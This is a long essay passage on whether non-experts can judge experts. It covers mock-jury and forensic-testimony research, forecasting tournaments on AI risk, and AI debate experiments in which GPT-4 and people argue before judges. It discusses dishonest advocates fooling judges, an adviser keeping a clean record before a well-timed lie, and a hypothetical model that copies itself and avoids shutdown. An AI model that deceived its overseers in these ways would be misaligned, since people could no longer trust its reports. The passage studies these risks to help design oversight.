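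Another approach is to remove the expert's reason to be biased by having an intermediary choose and pay the expert, who gives an opinion without knowing which side asked for it. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a medical malpractice trial with an expert on each side. They randomly varied whether the plaintiff's expert, the defendant's expert, or neither was blinded in this way.

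With two ordinary experts, 46 percent of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called that expert. Starting from 46 percent, that would mean about 63 percent finding negligence if the patient called the blinded expert and about 30 percent if the doctor did. Blinding also raised or lowered the damages by more than $100,000, depending on which side called the blinded expert.

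This effect is large, but it doesn't show that jurors judged the testimony better. In the case Robertson and Yokum wrote, the doctor's care was negligent, so the label moved jurors away from the right answer when the doctor had the blinded expert. The jurors still had good reason to trust someone who didn't know which side was asking. In real cases, blinded experts should be right more often than experts picked by one side, so trusting them should usually help jurors reach the right answer.

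Blinding would be less useful if a party could ask several blinded experts and call only one who agreed with it. Suppose each expert independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly supporting that party. If the party asks five, the chance that at least one will do so is 67 percent. Jurors would need to know how many experts had given an opinion as well as whether the one testifying was blinded.

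A later set of experiments, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016), found that blinding also made experts much more credible to civil juries that deliberated. In a criminal trial, a blinded expert helped the defence but not the prosecution.

What experts know about a case can also bias them. *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019) studied this with jurors at a county courthouse. The main prosecution witness was a forensic dentist, who might compare a bite mark with a suspect's teeth. Jurors found him less credible and were less likely to convict when he admitted under cross-examination either that his conclusion rested on subjective judgment or that he had seen irrelevant information that could have biased him. Thompson and Scurich suggest that experts can protect themselves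 from questions about bias by avoiding irrelevant information.

In the intelligence-test case, a similar admission had little effect. One difference is that the dentist was central to the prosecution's case, while the psychologist's testimony hardly affected verdicts even when her test was sound. Jurors in a criminal trial also have to be surer before they decide against the defendant, so a new doubt about the main witness may affect their verdict more. Lower trust in the dentist seems reasonable, but the experiment does not show that jurors could tell a biased conclusion from a correct one.

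### Flawed experts and dishonest ones

Mock trials are much simpler than real ones. Some participants read a transcript and others watch a video of about an hour, often without deliberating afterwards. In the 2025 experiment *The Message or the Messenger*, mock jurors in a murder case read short summaries of testimony from 11 witnesses. Jurors in a real trial might have more time to understand an expert, or more opportunity to become confused. Many participants are also students, who may follow scientific arguments more easily than the average juror.

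The experts in these trials had done poor research but were generally candid about it, which matters more for the problem of deception. Under cross-examination, the psychologist in the intelligence-test case explained that her expectations could have made the test invalid. An expert who wanted to deceive the jury could have denied having any expectations, or invented a convincing reason why they didn't matter. The jurors would then have had to decide whom to believe before they could consider the flaw.

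Some lies would be easier to expose than these flaws. If an expert falsely claims that her study had a control group, a lawyer can show jurors the published report, and they need no scientific training to see the contradiction. But the lawyer has to know where to look, and in these experiments he always did, because the researchers had created the flaw and written his questions. A lawyer facing an obfuscated argument might be sure that the expert was wrong and still not know what to ask.

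## Field evidence from courts and expert services

In a real trial, usually nobody knows for certain which side is right, so researchers can't check whether the verdict was correct. They can in a mock trial, where they know which expert's study is flawed because they wrote it. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, gives the example of lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether it had caused the plaintiffs' lymphoma, and some juries found for the plaintiffs while others found for the manufacturer. Some of those juries may have been wrong, but the verdicts may also have differed because some plaintiffs had stronger cases than others. One trial judge said there was credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate.

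### When trial judges and juries agree

When the correct verdict is unknown, researchers can compare the jury's verdict with a second verdict on the same case. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that went to a jury. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) did the same for about 300 serious criminal trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. In the table, each hung jury counts as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

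| Percent of trials | Kalven and Zeisel (1950s) | Eisenberg and colleagues (2000–2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 64 | 62 |
| Both would acquit | 14 | 13 |
| Only the trial judge would convict | 19 | 19 |
| Only the jury would convict | 3 | 6 |

Trial judges and juries agreed in 78 percent of the older cases and 75 percent of the newer ones. They would often agree by chance, because both convict most defendants. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculates that they would have agreed 62 percent of the time if their verdicts had been unrelated.

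Spencer also worked out what agreement implies about accuracy. Suppose the trial judge and the jury are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Excluding deadlocked juries, agreement in the newer cases was 77 percent, which gives a p of either 0.87 or 0.13. Both values fit because two deciders who are each wrong 87 percent of the time agree as often as two who are each right 87 percent of the time. The 0.87 estimate therefore assumes that juries are usually right.

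Even 87 percent is probably too high, because the trial judge and the jury hear the same witnesses, and a witness who misleads one may also mislead the other. Suppose a convincing but mistaken expert fools both of them in one case out of ten, and their errors in the other nine are independent. They could still agree 77 percent of the time, but the jury would be right in only about 76 percent of cases. Their agreement is therefore least useful as evidence of accuracy when a witness is most likely to deceive both.

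Using a more detailed model, Spencer estimated that about 10 percent of the convictions in the newer study were wrong, with a standard error of three percentage points. He warned against applying these figures to other courts, because the researchers had not chosen the cases at random. Agreement also varied from 64 percent in Washington to 89 percent in Phoenix, perhaps partly because different kinds of cases reached trial there. The trial judges' verdicts were hypothetical and had no consequences for defendants.

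When trial judges and juries disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Eisenberg and colleagues asked the trial judges to rate the evidence against the defendant from 1 to 7. In cases they rated 4, the judges would have convicted about 65 percent of defendants, while juries convicted about half. This looks more like a difference in bias than in sensitivity, because juries seemed to respond to the evidence much as judges did but wanted more of it before convicting.

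The researchers found little sign that complicated evidence caused disagreement. This is reassuring only if trial judges understand such evidence well, and Hans cites a finding that just 7.35 percent of federal judges had majored in science or technology. She also argues that jurors don't need to understand everything an expert says. In a trade secrets case she describes, complex chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, but an observer thought nearly all of them favoured a sensible verdict, because the fair outcome didn't require a scientist's understanding of the chemistry.

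### Convictions that DNA tests overturned

In a small number of old cases, DNA tests can show whether the verdict was correct. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, read the transcripts of 137 trials in which a forensic analyst testified for the prosecution and the jury convicted someone whom DNA later cleared. In 82 of the trials (60 percent), an analyst drew conclusions that misstated the scientific data or had no data to support them. This testimony came from 72 different analysts in 25 states.

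Gary Dotson's 1979 trial for rape shows how forensic testimony could mislead. An analyst told jurors that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11 percent of white people have. But the sample also contained fluids from Dotson's accuser, who had type B blood too. The B substances could have come entirely from her, so the test could not rule out any man. She later said she had invented the rape.

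A juror with no training could follow this once someone explained it, but usually nobody did. Defence lawyers rarely questioned analysts about their invalid claims, and defence experts testified in only 19 of the 137 trials. Garrett and Neufeld point out that courts often refuse to pay for an expert when the defendant can't afford one. The problem was therefore often that jurors heard only one expert and had no competing testimony to weigh.

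A second expert did not guarantee the right verdict either. At Gerald Davis's trial, blood tests on the semen had found characteristics that Davis did not have. The prosecution's analyst, Fred Zain, attributed the result to bacteria. The defence expert, who was paid $100 for his work, told jurors that the semen was certainly not from Davis. The jurors convicted Davis, and the state's highest court saw no injustice.

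Some false claims could be exposed without an expert. An analyst at Drew Whitley's trial testified that she could not say whether hairs from a stocking mask were his. The prosecutor then told jurors she had said she had no doubt. When the defence objected, the judge thought he remembered her saying she couldn't identify the hairs, but he wasn't sure what else she had said. He told the jurors to rely on their own memories. Reading them the transcript would have settled the matter, much as a guaranteed quotation can in an AI debate.

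These cases can't show how often jurors fall for bad testimony, because the sample excludes trials in which jurors saw through an analyst and acquitted the defendant. Nearly all the cases involved sexual assault, because DNA was most likely to settle who was guilty in those cases, and most of the convictions dated from the 1980s. There was almost always other evidence against the defendant. According to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, earlier studies of wrongful convictions had no control groups, so they could identify factors associated with these errors but not their causes. Garrett and Neufeld made no claim about whether the analysts were lying or mistaken.

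### The FBI's hair analysts

A later FBI review avoided part of this selection problem because it started with testimony by the bureau's own analysts about microscopic hair comparisons, rather than with known wrongful convictions. According to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), 26 of 28 analysts had made erroneous statements in their testimony or reports. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in cases where the hair evidence had implicated the defendant, the FBI found errors in 257 of 268 transcripts, or 96 percent. A 2018 update found errors in 93 percent of 484 cases.

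In one kind of error, analysts cited their own experience. In a 1990 kidnapping trial, the FBI's Michael Malone said that in 10,000 comparisons he had only twice been unable to tell apart hairs from two different people. But in ordinary casework, nobody tells the analyst whose hair it really was, so he would not have found out about most of his mistakes, and these figures don't show that his error rate was low.

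About half of FBI hair analysts' written reports contained errors, compared with 93 percent of their testimony. Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is the pressure to win convictions at trial. A lawyer could have caught some of the exaggerations without understanding hair analysis, by asking why the testimony was more certain than the report.

Cole and colleagues found the same kinds of errors in only 39 percent of the state and local cases in which the defendant was later exonerated, even though the FBI had trained hundreds of state and local analysts. In the other 61 percent, the analyst stayed within what the FBI considered acceptable, for example by saying that a hair was "consistent with" the defendant's.

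But such statements can mislead even when true. At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial, an analyst said that a hair from his shirt was similar to the victim's. She conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another and that she could call a match only "not impossible". The jury convicted Avery, and DNA later cleared him. If jurors gave the hair much weight, they misunderstood accurate testimony and were misled as they would be by a palter, whether or not anyone intended it.

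Cole and colleagues suspect that cautious testimony was as damaging as erroneous testimony, but they acknowledge they can't show this without knowing what happened in trials that ended in acquittal. They also report that in a Texas review of convictions that had not been overturned, 57 percent of the testimony was also acceptable by the FBI's standard. Cautious testimony may therefore appear in most wrongful convictions simply because most analysts outside the FBI were cautious.

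### Trial judges and attorneys as gatekeepers

Hans and Saks (2018) point out in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that trial judges must exclude unreliable science under *Daubert*, but that they too know less about the science than the experts they evaluate.

Kovera and McAuliff tested whether trial judges could recognise flawed research in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000). They gave the judges a description of an expert's research, varying whether the study was sound and whether a journal had published it after peer review. Only 17 percent of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither difference affected their decisions. The judges were not easily persuaded, but they would have excluded most of the sound research along with most of the flawed research.

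Trial judges with scientific training rated a sound study more highly than untrained judges did, and were less favourable to a study with a confound. The training may not have caused this difference, because judges who seek it out may already know more about research.

Before the jury experiment on intelligence testing described earlier, Chorn and Kovera (2019) asked 111 trial judges and 95 attorneys to evaluate psychological evidence of varying quality. Neither group's decisions depended on how reliable or valid the evidence was. *Assessment of the Commonsense Psychology Underlying Daubert* (Kovera, Russano and McAuliff, 2002) had already raised doubts about whether attorneys could recognise flawed research.

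Part of the problem may be that trial judges don't understand the legal tests they are supposed to use. In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges about the Supreme Court's criteria for scientific evidence. Only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, and about as few clearly understood error rates.

Participants in these studies made decisions on paper, without lawyers to argue about the evidence. But judges in real trials did not do obviously better in the cases Garrett and Neufeld reviewed. In Glen Woodall's case, the defence asked the court to exclude a chart because Zain had halved a blood-type statistic, supposedly to count only men. This was a mistake, since halving the number of people in a group doesn't halve the percentage with a given blood type. The trial judge left the dispute to the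 jurors, who may have assumed the court had already checked the evidence.

### Experts who lean towards their clients

An expert may be unknowingly biased towards the side that pays her. Psychologists call this adversarial allegiance. It is hard to study in real trials, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. If the prosecution's experts rate an offender as more dangerous than the defense's experts do, the prosecution may have chosen them for that reason.

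In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) removed the choice of which experts work for which side. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files using two standard risk assessments, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. The gap was larger on the assessment that left more room for personal judgment, and exceeded half a standard deviation there for some offenders.

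No lawyer in this experiment picked a sympathetic expert or promised more work for a helpful answer, so the gap could be larger in real cases. The experts may have been sincere, so a judge would do better to ask how much room for interpretation the method leaves than to look for signs of lying.

As with the pollution readings described earlier, averaging the two sides' scores would correct the bias only if both experts' scores were biased by the same amount toward their own sides, and a judge without expertise would have trouble telling whether they were.

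### Dentists, garages and repair shops

Outside court, researchers can pose as customers whose needs they already know and check what sellers tell them. In services such as dentistry and car repair, which economists call "credence goods," the seller also decides what the customer needs, and the customer may not be able to tell whether the work was necessary even after paying for it.

In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than a quarter recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with more free capacity were more likely to do so, which suggests that money influenced some of the advice. Dentists were not significantly less likely to recommend treatment when the patient appeared better informed. The study used only one patient, and some of the dentists may have made an honest mistake.

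A second opinion should help in a case like this. If each dentist independently has a one-in-four chance of recommending unnecessary treatment, two dentists will both recommend it only about 6 percent of the time. But they will disagree about 38 percent of the time, and the patient then has to decide which to believe. If both are too quick to treat the same harmless mark on an X-ray, their errors won't be independent and they will agree on the wrong answer more often.

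Showing a seller another expert's opinion may not be enough to change what the seller does. In *On the Value of Second Opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) told computer repair shops what another expert had said, and this did not lead to more successful repairs or lower prices. A second opinion can still help customers, who can use it to choose between shops or refuse the repair.

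For *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (2012), Henry Schneider took a car with known defects to a number of garages. He seemed likely to return to some of them, and told the others he was about to move away. Mechanics often missed real defects and sometimes recommended unnecessary repairs, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve their recommendations. One likely reason is that customers can easily compare prices but rarely learn that a repair was unnecessary, since the car runs just as well afterwards.

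## Forecasting tournaments, track records and confidence

A garage can give bad advice for years because its customers rarely find out. In a forecasting tournament, by contrast, participants estimate the probability of events such as an election result, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcome is known. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe these contests as a way to reveal who is more accurate on which topics. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. If the participants also argue with each other, researchers can later check whether the arguments moved people towards the side that proved right.

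Participants usually believe what they say, so tournaments provide evidence about disagreements with experts rather than about lies. But a judge who can't settle an honest dispute between knowledgeable people may do no better when one of them is lying.

### Paying experts to persuade

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or biological threats. The others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records on short-term political and economic questions. Like nonexpert judges, the superforecasters knew less about each subject than its specialists, but they were much better at estimating probabilities than most judges would be.

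The recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. It asked for explanations that would persuade others "in the right direction". Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two. Finally, they saw what other teams had predicted. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

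The institute also set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so on the longest-range questions it rewarded them for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. None of these payments directly rewarded persuading someone of the truth about the distant future, and an explanation could win votes even if it was wrong.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. At the start, AI experts gave a 6 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.5 percent. By the end, the figures were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger called persuasion "largely a wash". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed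 their minds, even among the most active participants.

Even this narrowing may not be due to persuasion. A comment on the announcement gives dropout rates of 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters, so the early and late figures may come partly from different people. Karger also thought news about AI safety might have reassured some experts.

He had read the discussions as they happened, and their quality varied. In some, an expert cited a philosopher's published estimates, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and they got no further. In others, someone pointed out a fact a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate changed the forecast. One participant later recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning.

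In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation, that people may look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when the outcome is too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

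Members of the public changed their estimates much more readily. In a separate survey, they gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Their median estimate fell to one in 30 million after the researchers showed them the probabilities of several rare events, without any argument about AI. A judge with no settled view may respond more to how someone asks the question than to the arguments.

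### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters (percent) | Domain experts (percent) |
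|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

A judge who always sided with the experts over the superforecasters would have been closer on AI but further off on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts did so by more.

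Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

The median forecast across all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Someone using the tournament's results would therefore have gained more by combining forecasts than by working out which group to trust. Combining forecasts helps less in a debate, where the judge has only two advocates and must pick one of two answers.

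So few forecasts changed during the tournament that the scores provide little evidence about whether arguments moved forecasters towards the side that proved right. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the rapid progress of AI since then does not show that the AI experts were wrong to lower their estimates of extinction risk. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent.

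### Two months on one disagreement

Perhaps the participants needed more time on fewer questions. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Both groups read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

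Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said the skeptics thought this had about a 1 percent chance. If it happened, their estimate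 of the risk would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. If it didn't, the worried group would become less worried. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The groups disagreed partly about what counts as evidence. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics distrusted such arguments and wanted evidence of real systems behaving dangerously. A debate consisting only of arguments would give the skeptics little of the evidence they wanted, even if the advocates were honest.

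The two groups also disagreed about timing. The median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045. But both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent.

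The researchers chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and many had held their views for years. A juror with no prior opinion might be easier to persuade, but not necessarily of the truth.

### Judging forecasters by their reasons

Someone's written reasons might show how good a forecaster they are, even if those reasons don't settle the question. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) tested whether computer models could judge skill from about 55,000 written explanations by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their best model correctly classified 77 percent of forecasters when distinguishing the top 200 from the bottom 200, and 65 percent when the task included nearly everyone.

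Another test used only each person's first explanation. Of the 100 forecasters that the best model ranked highest, 67 were in the more accurate half. When people were ranked by the accuracy of their first forecast, which required waiting for the outcome, the figure was 62.

Better forecasters wrote longer explanations, used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often and referred more to the past. They also expressed more uncertainty. But when Zong and colleagues compared forecasts by the same financial analysts, the more accurate forecasts expressed less uncertainty. Their explanation is that good forecasters are generally more cautious, but any one person is more likely to be right when they feel sure. If so, a judge can't interpret expressed uncertainty the same way when choosing between two experts and when deciding when to believe one of them. The evidence for this explanation is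 thin, since there were only 19 analysts.

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, examined how forecasters reasoned. One forecaster, asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, wrote about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored. Another used a comparison class, a set of similar cases that shows how often something happens, and noted that the last known launch was in 2017. The researchers also measured "dialectical complexity", or how far a writer grapples with opposing points of view.

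Both qualities correlated with accuracy, at about 0.2 among 485 forecasters recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and about 0.3 in a larger set of tournaments. If these qualities and accuracy both follow a bell curve, a judge who picks whichever of two forecasters scores higher on one of the qualities will pick the more accurate forecaster about 56 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.2 and 60 percent at 0.3. These rates are close to the 57 percent that an average lie detector would achieve when choosing between a liar and an honest speaker.

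Computer programs measured these qualities across many explanations, and a person reading one or two might notice less. When forecasters themselves ticked a box to say they had considered a comparison class, their answers correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's measure in the same year.

Most of these forecasters also had little reason to imitate a good forecaster's style. But in one year the organisers judged some of them on how well their explanations followed guidelines that recommended comparison classes. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this made people use comparison classes a little more but improved their accuracy only slightly. An advocate who knew that judges trusted base rates and phrases like "on the other hand" could add both to a false argument, and a language model could do so easily.

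### How long a record has to be

Past results are harder to fake than a writing style, and Goldman thought they might be a novice's best evidence. They are some evidence of skill. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years and found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time.

But it takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck. Suppose one forecaster is right about 70 percent of yes-or-no questions and another about 60 percent, and each answers a different set of 20. On average, they will get 14 and 12 right. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is:

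√[20 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)] = 3

This is larger than the expected lead of two, so the worse forecaster will be ahead about a fifth of the time and tied about a tenth. With more questions, the expected lead grows faster than the variation due to chance. For the better forecaster to be ahead 95 percent of the time, each needs to answer about 130 questions.

Fewer questions are enough if both forecasters answer the same ones, because the judge can ignore those that both get right or both get wrong. If the better forecaster alone is right on 15 percent of the questions and the worse one alone is right on 5 percent, about 60 questions are enough. Collecting that many answers on important subjects could still take years. The existential risk tournament had answers to only 38 questions after three years.

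A judge also needs to know how many records someone looked through to find an impressive one. If 100 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will get nine or more right.

### Confidence and past accuracy

People who don't know an adviser's record often rely on how confident the adviser sounds. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested when confidence makes advisers more credible. In their first study, expressing confidence made accurate advisers more credible, but confident advisers who were inaccurate had little credibility. When feedback about accuracy was unavailable or costly, people relied on confidence instead.

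Similarly, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* that an error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail. After an error, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a confident one.

Feedback doesn't always have this effect. *Being An Expert Doesn’t Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* (2011), a blog post that quotes *New Scientist*, describes an experiment by Moore in which volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weight from photographs. They preferred advice from a confident source, even one with a poor record. In the betting game by Kurvers and colleagues, clients saw the result of every round but still came to favour the adviser who lied.

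These results fit the idea that an advocate's confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy unless someone checks her claims. An advocate who expects the judge to learn the answer has a reason not to overstate her case. If nobody will check, she can sound certain about everything, and an honest opponent who admits some doubt may look weaker.

### A good record before a lie

Even with a long track record, a judge can't identify an adviser who plans to lie later. Suppose that of 100 advisers, 60 are honest experts, 30 are guessing, and 10 are equally expert but will lie once enough is at stake. The judge asks each of them ten yes-or-no questions and keeps those who get every answer right. Each guesser has about a one in a thousand chance of passing, so almost all of them fail. All 60 honest experts and all 10 future liars pass, so the future liars' share rises from 10 to about 14 percent. More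 questions of the same kind won't remove them, because they give the same answers as the honest experts.

A good record can still discourage lying while the adviser has future work to lose. If he earns $100 per job by answering honestly, and one lie would earn him $5,000 but end the relationship, he earns more by staying honest as long as he expects more than 50 further jobs. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) found some restraint of this kind in an experimental joint venture. Leaders with private information about likely returns protected their credibility by passing up some chances to recommend investments that could have profited them. But the incentive to stay honest weakens as the relationship nears its end, and a large enough gain from one lie can outweigh it at any time.

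Secret checks would make it harder for an adviser to save lies for the right moment. If the judge checks a random 5 percent of answers and the adviser can't tell which, an adviser who lies 40 times has about a 13 percent chance of escaping detection. Laboratories similarly hide test samples among a forensic examiner's ordinary cases. But this requires someone who knows the right answers, and checked questions that look like the unchecked ones. A forecaster asked about human extinction by 2100, for example, knows that nobody will be able to score the answer for decades.

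## AI debate experiments in which the judge cannot see the text

Many early experiments on AI debate asked about short stories that the advocates had read and the judge had not. They used stories because anyone who has read one can say what happened in it, whereas nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades.

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Researchers pick hard questions; Michael and colleagues, for instance, used ones that everyone with unlimited time had answered correctly and most people with only 45 seconds had answered incorrectly. The judge chooses between the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had found most tempting.

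### Short arguments that didn't help

In the first experiments of this kind, judges could see the story, but only briefly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 hired writers argued for the right or the wrong answer in at most 500 characters, backed by one to three excerpts. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges, recruited through Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds per question. They saw the story alone in some rounds, the story and the excerpts in others, and the story, excerpts and arguments in others.

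The excerpts made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not. Judges did best when they had the story and the excerpts without any arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, though they were no more or less accurate than the rest.

The writers in the earlier experiment had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in a false argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers also gave judges up to five minutes and kept only the better half of the 32 people they tried out. These judges were right 72 percent of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 75 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges should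 answer only if they were at least 75 percent sure, judges gave about five right answers for every wrong one, with or without the arguments.

Michael and colleagues suggest two reasons for these results. Judges may have learned so much from skimming the story that they paid little attention to the arguments. Also, after the single rebuttal, the writers never had to defend what they had written, so they risked little by stretching the truth.

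### Debaters who had to answer back

Michael and colleagues changed both conditions. Their judges saw only the excerpts of the story that debaters chose to quote, and a debate could always continue for another round. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument.

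The judge began each debate by estimating the probabilities. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions, gave new probabilities after each round and decided when to stop. A consultant could write twice as much, so that judges had the same amount to read per round in both formats. The software showed the judge nothing until both debaters had finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer.

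The researchers also had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, argue before the same human judges.

| Advocates | Format | Sessions | Judges correct (percent) | Average rounds | Judges' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84 | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74 | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78 | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80 | 4.2 | −1.16 |

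When the advocates were human, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40 percent of the time. The researchers estimate that even someone who had read the story would score only about 92.5 percent, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

With GPT-4, there was no significant difference between debate and consultancy, largely because it was a poor liar. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, but 74 percent when it argued for the right one. The researchers think judges could recognize the dishonest consultant by its clumsy lies, but could not be fully sure that the honest one was telling the truth. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people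 did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. This result provides little evidence about today's models, which are far more capable.

One question asked in both formats shows how an opponent can help. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans, and the judge has to say why. The right answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans.

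A human consultant arguing for the wrong answer kept quoting what Pashkov tells the Cubans in the story: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge asked what evidence someone could give for the other answer, and later asked for the story's first and last 500 characters. The consultant cooperated, and even mentioned that the Cubans were later arrested. After 11 rounds the judge gave the wrong answer a 60 percent probability, but suspected that "evidence could be being hidden here".

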